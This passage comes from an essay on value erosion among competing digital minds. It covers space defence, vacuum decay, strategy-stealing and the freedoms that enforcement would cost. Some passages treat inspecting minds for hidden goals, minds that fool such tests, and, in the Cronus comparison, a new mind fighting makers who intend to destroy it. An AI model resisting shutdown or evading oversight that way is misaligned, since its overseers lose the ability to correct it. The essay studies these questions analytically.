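
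A permanent alliance like the one Bostrom suggested for eudaemonic agents might hold off a stronger rival, but not for ever if it only defends itself. In a world of ten equal powers, nine might form an alliance and spend some of their wealth on friendship and art. If the tenth spends everything on growth and gains 1 percent a year on each of them, it will be as strong as all nine together after 221 years.

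With a handicap of one millionth, the same change would take 2.2 million years. An alliance with a larger handicap would have to limit its rival's growth while it still could, and in doing so it would be acting as a singleton.

### Why distance may protect a star system

Hunter-gatherers on remote islands once kept their way of life without needing a treaty with farmers or an army to match theirs, because the farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi suggests as an example the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. Distance might protect star systems in the same way, since they are much further apart than islands.

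One commenter on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* put the chance that space favours defence at about 80 percent. On this view, distant resources take so much time and energy to reach that whoever arrives first can fortify them. The holder could then protect them with a small fraction of its wealth unless an attacker spent far more.

Physics partly supports this. An attacker has to accelerate every tonne it sends and slow it down on arrival, while a defender can use the mass and energy of a whole star. A moving target is also hard to hit. From ten light years away, an attacker sees a space habitat as it was ten years ago, and a laser beam takes another ten years to arrive, so the attacker must predict where the habitat will be after 20 years of unseen movement. If the habitat changes its speed at random by one metre per second, it could end up 630,000 kilometres from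 the expected position, further than the Moon is from Earth. A self-steering missile could correct for this, but the defenders might see it coming and destroy it.

Another commenter replied that the most efficient structures may be too unwieldy to move out of the way. If a huge, fragile structure captures all of a star's light and movable habitats capture only half, whoever chooses safety gives up half of the star's energy.

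The size of the attacker matters too. If each unit of output used for defence cancels 100 units of attack, a system that devotes 1 percent of its output to defence can hold off everything that one similar system produces. Using all its output, it can hold off a hundred. A rival with a million systems could still overwhelm it and regain the lost resources over the following billions of years. A defensive advantage therefore protects slow growers only if it exceeds the lead their rivals eventually build up.

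They may not need protection forever. Assadi mentions that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. Each group would then be safe from the others, though rivals within a group could still fight. To benefit from this, powers with good values would have to hold enough territory when the separation came, and might have to postpone what they care about until then.

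The commenter who favoured defence concluded that leaving power maximizers alone would lose only about 20 percent of the future's expected value. This seems too low, because good defences would also protect whatever a power maximizer seizes in the race for unclaimed stars. They would protect cruel rulers too. Another commenter pointed out that if a distant star system became full of suffering, nobody could fight a just war to end it. That commenter wanted very competent government in space even if defence turned out to be easy, and wanted people to work out how the powers would behave before sending any probes, which may be impossible to call back.

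### Weapons that destroy the prize

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone expected some independent power to eventually use weapons such as vacuum decay unless something governed all such powers. Distance offers no protection from vacuum decay, a spreading collapse of space that would leave nothing to defend.

The commenter who thought space 80 percent likely to favour defence also put the chance that somebody could cause something like vacuum decay at around 40 percent. Another reader found these views contradictory. The commenter explained that by favouring defence they meant that whoever reaches resources first can easily keep others from taking them. Vacuum decay gives nobody any resources, so it is a separate danger. If the two estimates are independent, the chance that space favours defence and nobody could cause such an event is 0.8 ×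 0.6, or 48 percent.

Most agents would not gain from setting off such a collapse, but a few might. An agent could threaten it to extort resources from the others. One that wanted to use its resources quickly might benefit from carrying out the threat, because more patient rivals would lose interest in the doomed region around the collapse, and the agent could use that region until the collapse arrived. A single accident or fanatic would also be enough to set one off.

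Stone relied on a survey for a 50 percent chance that vacuum decay is possible, but one reader pointed out that this figure was for whether it could happen in principle. The survey found a much lower chance that technology could trigger it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything that physics permits. The reader countered that physics permits a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody will ever build one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter.

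Flight would help for a while. If settlers leave at 99 percent of the speed of light and somebody triggers a collapse behind them a million years later, the collapse would take another 99 million years to catch them, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Until then, civilization would survive only in a thin shell of settlers who could never stop moving outward.

A more hopeful reply is that people who foresaw the danger would deal with it before they left. For example, they could send AI monitors on every ship to prevent forbidden research. If the weapon required the energy of many stars, the powers could also agree that none of them may own that much, and join forces against any that did. Stone has considered such a limit and worries that a few powers might reject it and pool their resources. Both remedies are treaties, so if these weapons exist, a civilization would still need coordination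 even if defense had a strong advantage.

### Where copying a rival fails

Good values may survive without treaties or fortifications if they don't put the agents who hold them at a competitive disadvantage. If Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is right, good agents that start with 99 percent of all resources should still hold about 99 percent in the long run.

People who care mostly about the present will not copy a rival that invests everything. If the holders of the 99 percent invest only a hundredth of it and spend the rest, they start with slightly less than half of the invested wealth. Christiano called this a one-time advantage for the rival, because the shares should stay constant from then on. Dai replied that even one such loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value.

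Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy they didn't understand. An AI assistant that respects its user's short-term wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, while a rival AI with no user has no such constraint. Christiano answered that the user could give a broader instruction, such as to gain influence useful for many purposes and keep the user in control of it. The assistant, helped by an even smarter AI, would judge which resources were useful. A successor civilization would have less of this problem because its members would be intelligent themselves, but the problem could return if slow old minds employed much faster ones.

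Carlsmith lists several other ways the assumption could fail, which differ in how much harm they would do and whether anything could be done about them.

**Moral limits.** A refusal to lie, cheat or steal can be an advantage if others know about it. For example, if lying raises the profit on each deal by 30 percent but drives away a quarter of a trader's partners, the liar earns 2.5 percent less than an honest trader. This advantage disappears where nobody can detect the lies. The problem is harder if the winning strategy is itself cruel, such as keeping workers in constant fear. Good agents could keep up by copying it, but they would then cause the suffering they wanted to prevent.

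**Vulnerable dependants.** Agents who care about biological humans, or about digital minds that can't look after themselves, need to protect them. Caring for these dependants takes a smaller share of a civilization's resources as it grows. If it takes a tenth of one star's output, a civilization with a thousand stars uses only 0.01% of its output. But a rival can also take dependants hostage. The ransom depends on how much their protectors love them, so it could grow as the protectors gained resources.

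Some agents will want to think carefully about what is good before they act, and the delay could put them at a disadvantage. If two civilizations start ten light years apart and one launches probes at almost the speed of light, the probes will reach the other in little more than ten years. If the other spends 20 years deciding what to do, it will find itself surrounded. It could launch probes first and send their instructions later, as Shulman's Eudaimonians might, but it would still have to decide quickly whether launching was wise. Carlsmith also points out that a careless agent may win by a strategy that it would reject on reflection. A commenter on the talk added that a hurried launch leaves less time to put safeguards in place everywhere.

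**Unequal ease of persuasion.** Some values may be easier to spread than others, whatever methods their supporters use. Suppose one group holds a good value, another holds a rival value, and both grow equally fast. Each year, 1 percent of the first group convert to the rival value and half a percent of the second convert to the good one. If the good value starts with 99 percent of the population, its share falls to half in about 91 years and eventually settles at a third. Its holders could refuse to listen to their rivals, but they might then miss arguments that would correct their own mistakes.

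Agents that don't care whether their values change can skip the loyalty checks on their successors. They may lose their own values as a result, but careful agents still fall behind them. Treaties with them may not last, because their successors may want something else.

Carlsmith concedes that this method is slightly unfair, because he can choose whichever rival would do best against good values. A rival might also have moral limits, or weak dependants of its own. Real competition will not try every possible set of values, so the most dangerous ones may never appear. There may also be no single ranking of competitiveness, since a value that does badly against one rival in one place may do well elsewhere. In Carlsmith's example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

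One comment on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* suggests that people disagree so much about the assumption because they mean different things by "values". Some mean goals, such as filling the universe with paperclips, which needn't affect how an agent behaves until the end. Others mean the habits by which a creature or a culture survives. An agent whose goal is a kind world might be ruthless for a million years to bring it about, but if kindness is a way of treating people, a kind agent loses it as soon as it copies a ruthless rival.

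### Whether competition produces kindness

Beren Millidge argues that if values are partly habits of survival, competition might create good ones as well as remove them. He starts with plankton, which come in a great many kinds even though they live in much the same water everywhere and compete about as fiercely as any creature can. If such competition always led to a single best type, one kind should have replaced all the others. Energy that an organism uses for one ability is not available for another, so specialists can coexist, and each new species creates openings for others.

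The plankton example shows only that competition can preserve variety. For evidence about values, Millidge turns to human beings, who evolved under harsh competition and still came to love their friends. A group whose members cooperate can usually defeat people who act alone. Affection helps to hold such a group together, while anger and envy lead its members to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Curiosity and play are ways of exploring. Societies then turned these drives into ideals such as justice, honour and duty, and taught those ideals to their children. Bostrom attributes much of our good fortune to a temporary escape from competition, but Millidge thinks such an escape mostly lets values drift at random.

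He expects cooperative values to evolve only under certain conditions, which AI systems might not meet.

**Similar power.** The members of a society can restrain a bully who is stronger than any one of them, as long as the bully is weaker than all of them together. An agent stronger than all the rest combined doesn't need to cooperate.

**Repeated dealings and reputation.** Agents who will meet again, and who remember how others behaved, have a reason to treat one another well. AI systems might sustain this kind of cooperation better than humans, since they could live indefinitely, forget nothing and perhaps read one another's thoughts. But if monitoring became perfect, nobody could cheat undetected, and minds would no longer need values such as honesty to cooperate.

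Humans want many things, so they can nearly always find something to trade. Two AI systems that each want only one thing, such as paperclips or staplers, may find less to trade. Some such systems might merge their goals instead.

**Limited computation.** Millidge thinks of moral rules as shortcuts. Hardly anyone can work out every consequence of a theft, so people learn not to steal. Suppose an honest trader earns 3 units in each of 1,000 deals, and could safely have cheated in 10 of them for 5 units instead. Honesty then earns the trader 3,000 units, 20 fewer than cheating in those 10 deals would have. If checking each deal for a safe chance to cheat uses computing worth more than 0.02 units, the honest trader still does better than one who checks. If it uses less, the calculating trader does better, and might behave well in 990 of the 1,000 deals without valuing honesty at all.

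Critics, including Carlsmith, reply that this kind of cooperation might not extend to the weak. It developed among humans of roughly similar power, and our treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Millidge largely accepts this objection. He claims only that competition can produce goodness, and he grants that AI systems might cooperate with one another but leave humans out. Within a successor civilization, the same could happen to any mind too far behind the others to be useful to them.

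They also object that useful cooperation isn't the same as caring about someone. A partner who helps only while it benefits them will leave when it no longer does. Human evolution gives some reason for hope, because it began with what was useful and still produced real attachment. People look after dying parents and grieve for their pets, though neither does much to spread their genes. A plausible explanation is that evolution could produce only rough rules, such as to love those one lives with, and that people follow these rules even where love brings no advantage. If so, much of what is best in human kindness comes from the imprecision of those rules, and minds that could calculate more exactly when kindness benefits them might have much less of that kindness.

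## What enforcement would cost digital minds in freedom

World authorities, treaties between rivals and permanent alliances would all have to stop some minds from doing things that competition rewards. How much freedom those minds lose depends on the rules. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that freedom of thought, speech and reproduction would need adapting for minds with superhuman abilities in those areas, much as campaign finance laws limit the free speech of billionaires.

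The table lists six kinds of rule, roughly from mild to severe.

| Rule | What it is meant to stop | Freedom it limits | If one group is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on the fastest growers | Minds that spend on friendship or art falling behind | Use of one's own wealth | Its share of all wealth keeps growing |
| Licences to copy | The lineages that copy most taking over | Reproduction | It becomes the majority |
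| Bans on certain goals | Power maximizers gaining ground | Thought, and the choice of which minds to create | Power maximizers grow there until they can defend themselves |
| Limits on self-modification | Values changing with each redesign | Changing one's own mind | It adopts every improvement first |
| Inspection of minds | Hidden goals and secret copying | Mental privacy | Offenders move to its computers |
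| Limits on leaving for space | A race for unclaimed stars | Emigration | Nobody may be able to catch it |

Exemptions undermine every one of these rules, so a group that adopts strict rules on its own will probably fall behind. Bostrom and Shulman don't want the most ethical companies and countries to accept rules so burdensome that less scrupulous rivals overtake them. They would rather many parties act together.

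They also have a reason, independent of value erosion, to want strong enforcement. Suppose a war, revolution or mass confiscation strikes a human society every 50 years. In a society that lives a thousand times as fast, the same rate per subjective year would bring one every 18 days, or about 1,600 in an 80-year human life. Biological humans could hardly expect to survive that many.

### Licences to copy

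Requiring digital minds to get a licence before copying themselves would restrict their freedom more than a tax would, because regulators would decide who may exist rather than only take wealth. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what we would do if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think governments would soon limit births, because otherwise a few people could bankrupt any welfare system. If we would accept such limits for ourselves, we can apply them to digital minds without treating those minds as inferior.

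They suggest that parents could post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or that a government could hand out permits under a quota. The two policies would affect selection differently. Suppose a mind needs 1 unit a year to live and investments yield 5 percent, so the bond is 20 units. A mind with 2,000 units can afford 100 copies, and a mind with 10 units can afford none. The bond keeps the copies out of poverty, but the richest lineages still multiply fastest, so selection continues to favour whatever makes minds rich. An equal quota would stop this if nobody could sell their permits.

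Even with a quota on the total population, a company could delete a mind and immediately run the newest model on the same hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make this common. Scarce permits would increase that pressure, because each old mind would be using a permit that could go to a more productive one. Values could then change as fast as before, even if the population never grew. To prevent this, the law would have to give existing minds a right not to be deleted, as well as taking away their right to copy themselves freely.

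Licences might also benefit new minds. Human parents usually love their children, but a company that makes workers for profit may not care how they fare. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want regulators to stop anyone from creating minds whose lives would not be good enough, whether because of how they were made or how others would treat them.

### Votes for copies

Copying can also overturn a constitution. Suppose 1,000 voters split 600 to 400 over a law. If one member of the minority makes 201 copies of itself, the minority wins by one vote. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society that can mass-produce supporters for any cause must either regulate their creation or give up the rule of one person, one vote.

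In their earlier paper, they suggested that anyone who makes copies might have to split their own vote with the copies. This protects the old majority, perhaps too well. Suppose a civilization begins with a million minds, and 1,000 of them make a billion copies each. The minds that never copied themselves would hold 99.9 percent of the votes while making up only a millionth of the population, so a tiny hereditary class would make the laws for almost everyone.

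Bostrom and Shulman also propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They still allow a government to limit the political power of illegally made copies, so that whoever made them doesn't gain from the crime. This seems reasonable as a deterrent, but it punishes the copies for something their creator did. It might help to give the copies full votes once the dispute that prompted their creation is over.

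### Changing one's own mind

Bans on certain goals and limits on self-modification both restrict what a mind may become. Self-modification has good uses, such as breaking an addiction or making it easier to keep a promise. But a mind may adopt a motive without foreseeing its drawbacks, and the new motive may make it unwilling to change back. Bostrom and Shulman worry especially about employers, religions and political movements that press minds to install extreme loyalty in themselves. Rival groups might then demand ever more loyalty.

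One of their safeguards, which resembles Bostrom's safety pacts, lets a saved earlier state of the mind veto a change. This would catch many mistakes, but it also gives a person's past self power over their present self. Someone who became devout at 20 and lost their faith at 40 might need their 20-year-old self's permission to remain a nonbeliever. A deadline for vetoes would limit this power, but a slow change of values might not become obvious until after the deadline.

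### The case for inspecting minds

These limits would have little effect if minds could break them in private. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including privately owned computers, partly because an owner could secretly create, imprison, mistreat or kill a mind. A very capable mind might also create conscious beings within its own thoughts and abuse them, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law may need to regulate private thought.

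Bostrom made a more general case for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it becomes much better at preventing crimes and governing itself globally. Hanson's post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes a scenario in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. To protect a city, governments would have to prevent almost everybody from using common materials, because guarding rare ones would no longer work.

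The forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes Bostrom's conclusion that humanity will remain vulnerable until it has both strong preventive policing and strong global governance. He considers this a reason for more surveillance, though other considerations could outweigh it. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* stresses that this claim is limited. Bostrom says the reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious act could kill billions.

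Value erosion usually takes much longer to do harm than a bomb does. Suppose one mind in a trillion has a banned goal, and its lineage grows 1 percent a month faster than everyone else's. The lineage will take 174 years to reach one mind in a thousand. An authority could find it through an occasional census of who owns what, without reading anyone's thoughts. If the lineage instead doubles every day, the authority must find it in days or weeks. There is therefore a strong case for constant inspection only against types that can multiply very fast or do great damage while they are still few.

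Digital minds might submit to inspection without giving up all their secrets. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital mind that acts as an inspector. It has full access to a computer, reports whether any crime is taking place and discards its memory of everything else. Its code could be public so that everyone could check how it works. They add that cryptography might make some things easier to hide than they are today.

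An inspector that forgets everything except what it has to report protects trade secrets and embarrassing thoughts. It does much less to protect dissent, because what it reports depends on what the law counts as a crime. A dictator could have it ask every citizen's mind whether it wished the government would fall, and the yes-or-no answers would identify every opponent.

### One false alarm in ten thousand

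Even an honest authority makes mistakes. If it inspects a trillion minds for a banned goal, and its test wrongly flags one innocent mind in 10,000, it will flag about 100 million innocent minds. If 1,000 minds have the goal and the test catches 99 percent of them, only about one flagged mind in 100,000 has it.

The authority could act only against minds that fail several tests. If the errors in each test are independent, the results are:

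| Tests a mind must fail | Innocent minds that fail them all | Guilty minds caught, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 990 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 980 |
| 3 | 1 | 970 |

Three tests almost eliminate false accusations, but the 30 guilty minds that escape may be enough to start again. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A harmless mind that fails because it thinks in an unusual way will probably fail again, and so will all its copies. If it has a billion copies, the authority will wrongly accuse a billion minds. A guilty mind that can fool the test may also have a billion copies that can fool it.

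Frequent inspection makes false alarms common. An innocent mind tested once a year has about a 1 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a century, but daily testing raises that chance to 97 percent.

False alarms do less harm if the authority pauses suspects instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing the states of some early AI systems so that society can later compensate them for restrictions it imposed for safety. The authority could likewise compensate suspects that turn out to be innocent, but the compensation would have to be large. If the economy doubles every month, a mind that is paused for a year with its wealth frozen will wake with 1/4,096 of its former share of the economy.

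Threatening individual minds also won't deter them if they don't fear punishment. The members of a superorganism, for example, may accept deletion for the group's sake. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created the minds. But a sanction on the group will often hurt copies that did nothing wrong.

### No way out

Limits on leaving for space would protect those who stay behind by keeping settlers from escaping the law and winning a race for resources. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the vast majority of resources are in space, even within our Solar System. A society that reached these resources first could outgrow its neighbours and then easily coerce them.

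Bans on space settlement would also stop digital minds from leaving. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that a world government would be dangerous because the people it harmed could not "vote with their feet". For minds under a single authority on Earth, space may be the only place to go. A temporary ban is a smaller loss, but it can still last a very long time for a digital mind. If Bostrom's singleton postponed settlement for a few thousand years, the fastest minds would experience the wait as millions of years.

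### Permanent tyranny

The power to license, inspect and redesign minds would be very useful to a tyrant. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand (quoted by Caplan on Econlib, 2008). He also argued that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could bring this one about.

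In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan argued that past totalitarian states fell because they needed successors who still believed in the system. While free countries exist, such a state must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may destroy their belief. Caplan therefore feared any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any political movement towards world government. Copying loyal digital minds would solve that problem, and a singleton would have no free neighbours for its future leaders to learn from.

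The police are the group most likely to be exempt from the rules they enforce. They may need to copy themselves quickly in an emergency and to keep their plans secret. If only the police are allowed to copy themselves quickly, they could become the majority of the population as well as the government. Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to share control over any AI police or army, partly to prevent coups. This would help as long as those parts of society remained independent of one another.

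Minds under such a regime might suffer a great deal. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes a "digital totalitarianism", in which a state denies rights to AI systems that deserve moral consideration and uses them for national goals in ways that make them suffer. It describes lasting totalitarianism as not particularly likely, because a regime would face technical difficulties and resistance. But resistance is a weaker safeguard if designers can remove the minds' wish to resist.

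Whether enforcement is worth the risk depends on how bad permanent tyranny would be compared with value erosion. Suppose a world authority would cut the chance of value erosion from 20 percent to 5 percent but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 1 percent to 10 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the authority is worth having, because the total risk falls from 21 percent to 15 percent. If tyranny is twice as bad, the weighted total rises from 22 to 25, and the authority does more harm than good. It is reasonable to count tyranny as worse, because it could be full of misery, while a world of mindless machines would only lack joy.

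### Stagnation

A kind and competent authority could still do harm by making everyone too similar. Hanson has long worried that a single world culture would drift into harmful habits with no rivals to expose them. Suppose each society has a 2 percent chance per century of adopting a ruinous custom. If there are a hundred societies, about two will adopt one each century, and the rest can see what happens and avoid it. A single world society is more likely than not to adopt one within 3,500 years, and it will have no other society to learn from.

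Bostrom's fossilized world is the extreme case, and Carlsmith has a similar fear. In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, he says that human morality is incoherent and still has a lot to learn, including lessons that people will find uncomfortable. Past moral progress depended partly on competition that nobody planned. An authority that stopped all such competition might preserve mistakes along with good values.

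Carlsmith compares suppressing future rivals to the Greek myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. The comparison fits bans on new kinds of mind quite closely, since the makers of those minds destroy or forbid them for what they might become. Cronus missed one child, Zeus, who did overthrow him. A new mind that might have lived peacefully with its makers has a reason to fight them if it learns that they intend to destroy it.

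Even so, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need to constrain competition a good deal, at least when it involves power maximizers. He says that ending all competition might take a "fractal totalitarianism", with control at every level of society, but he doubts that going that far is necessary. Present economies allow most kinds of competition and forbid a few, such as violence.

### Banning only power maximizers

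A law against only power maximizers would leave nearly everyone free to think, copy and experiment, but it would be hard to decide who counts as one. Carlsmith notes that agents can value power for its own sake to different degrees, and he has become uncomfortable with treating some of them as a common enemy. He prefers bargains that include everyone where possible.

Because the desire for power for its own sake is a matter of degree, selection can continue below any legal limit. Suppose minds can place a weight between 0 and 1 on such power, and a mind with weight *w* grows 2*w* percent a month faster than one with none. The law bans weights above 0.5. Minds with a legal weight of 0.49 grow almost 1 percent a month faster than minds with no such desire. If they start as one in a million, they will be the majority after 118 years.

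The ban still excludes the most extreme agents and slows the change, which would give the authority time for milder measures, such as a tax that cancels the remaining advantage. Bostrom similarly says that a singleton could be quite minimal and permit novelty, since it could step in later if some development threatened its constitution. Stepping in later works well against types that take a century to spread, but it fails if the authority waits until the new type has enough votes or weapons to refuse.

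### Minds that agree by design

Rules might seem to take no freedom from minds that sincerely want to obey them. The Next Web (2019) lists four remedies that Bostrom considered for a vulnerable world, one of which is to ensure that no large population has the full human range of motives. Doing this to humans would be appalling even if it were possible, but designers of digital minds have to choose the minds' motives anyway.

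Shulman and Bostrom consider such a design as a way to protect humans who share the world with far more numerous digital minds. They imagine giving 99.99 percent of resources to minds that can turn them into well-being very efficiently, and 0.01 percent to humans. Digital minds could create so much wealth that both sides might consider this nearly as good as getting everything. They suggest maintaining the bargain by creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it and to design successors that will do the same. A successor civilization could protect its own weaker members in the same way.

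Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to shape someone's preferences so precisely. People accept that parents teach children to respect existing institutions, but many would object if parents instilled that respect by editing genes. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between engineering a child and designing a digital mind. A child has a natural default that the parents could leave alone, while the maker of a digital mind must choose some set of preferences. An engineered human might also feel guilty or thwarted because the new desire conflicts with others, but a designer might be able to give a digital mind preferences that fit together.

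These are good reasons to think that design as such isn't wrong, but they don't show that the resulting consent can justify a rule. Consent normally matters because the person could have refused and is usually a good judge of their own interests. A mind designed to agree could not have refused in any meaningful sense. Its agreement is also weak evidence of its interests, because its designers could have made it agree to almost anything.

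Suppose one mind accepts a limit on copying and otherwise has a rich and happy life, while another works in constant fear and approves of that too. Both consent sincerely, so we can't tell from their consent which of them has been wronged. Bostrom and Shulman take a similar view. They say nobody should use an AI that can give informed consent for work without it, but that engineered consent is not a reliable protection. They also warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They think we should avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

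We therefore have to judge the rules by the lives they allow. As a check, we could ask minds that nobody designed to like the rules, such as saved copies of people from before the rules existed. If they also found a limit on copying reasonable, we would have less reason to distrust the designed minds' agreement. The older minds might be prejudiced against new ways of living, so we should treat their verdict as evidence without letting them veto the rules.

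Some critics think this approach is too human. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that Bostrom and Shulman seem to be adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic concepts won't survive an intelligence explosion. Reproductive freedom, for example, assumes we can tell a parent from a child, which is hard if minds can split and merge. This makes rights harder to define, but minds like these could still suffer, and somebody would still have to decide what others may do to them.

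### Many communities under one law

Enforcement might restrict freedom less if it covered only relations between communities and let each one choose its own way of life. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed something like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that no single society would suit everyone, so his utopia is a framework in which people can form very different communities and leave the ones they dislike.

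In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (2026), Max Ramsahoye revises the idea for a world with advanced AI, using Hanson's distinction between a utopia's garden (life inside a community), its wall (the community's border) and its world (the system that all the communities share). One expansionist culture may absorb the rest if the walls are too open, but if they are too closed, communities trap their members and stop learning from one another. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote part of the paper, calls this the "symmetry problem" because the measures that prevent each danger tend to cause the other.

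Ramsahoye wants everyone to have the right to leave a community, to enter others and to found new ones. The shared system would stop expansionist cultures from spreading. Some might accept a secure territory as better than nothing, or pretend to until they were strong enough to take more. Ramsahoye adds that if attacks by persuasion outpace defences against them, containment won't work and the system may have to exclude such cultures or even eliminate them. It may also have to intervene in communities that won't let their members leave.

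Rights of exit don't stop selection between communities, so the fastest-growing one could still end up owning nearly everything. The law they share could prevent this by giving each community a fixed share of energy and territory that it could neither sell nor enlarge. If a community's members then copied themselves without limit, they would crowd only their own community, and the law could leave its internal affairs unregulated.

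But crowded minds would want to leave. Their right to leave would be useless if no other community had to admit them, but if communities had to admit them all, a fast-copying culture could take over its neighbours by sending enough migrants to outvote them. Making copies share a vote might solve part of this problem, and migrants could bring their share of their old community's energy. But each share would shrink as the community's members copied themselves, perhaps to less than a mind needs to live.

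A right of exit is also harder to protect for digital minds than for humans. A human prisoner has a body that others can see and count, but a community could run a million captive minds on a computer that outsiders thought was forecasting the weather. To make sure everyone was free to leave, inspectors would need access to every computer in every community, including the communities whose members most valued privacy.

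Ramsahoye also describes how a community could design its members never to want to leave. If inspectors offered them a way out, they would all sincerely refuse. The only way to prevent this is to regulate how communities create new minds, so the common law would need licences and inspections that go far beyond the minimal state Nozick defended.
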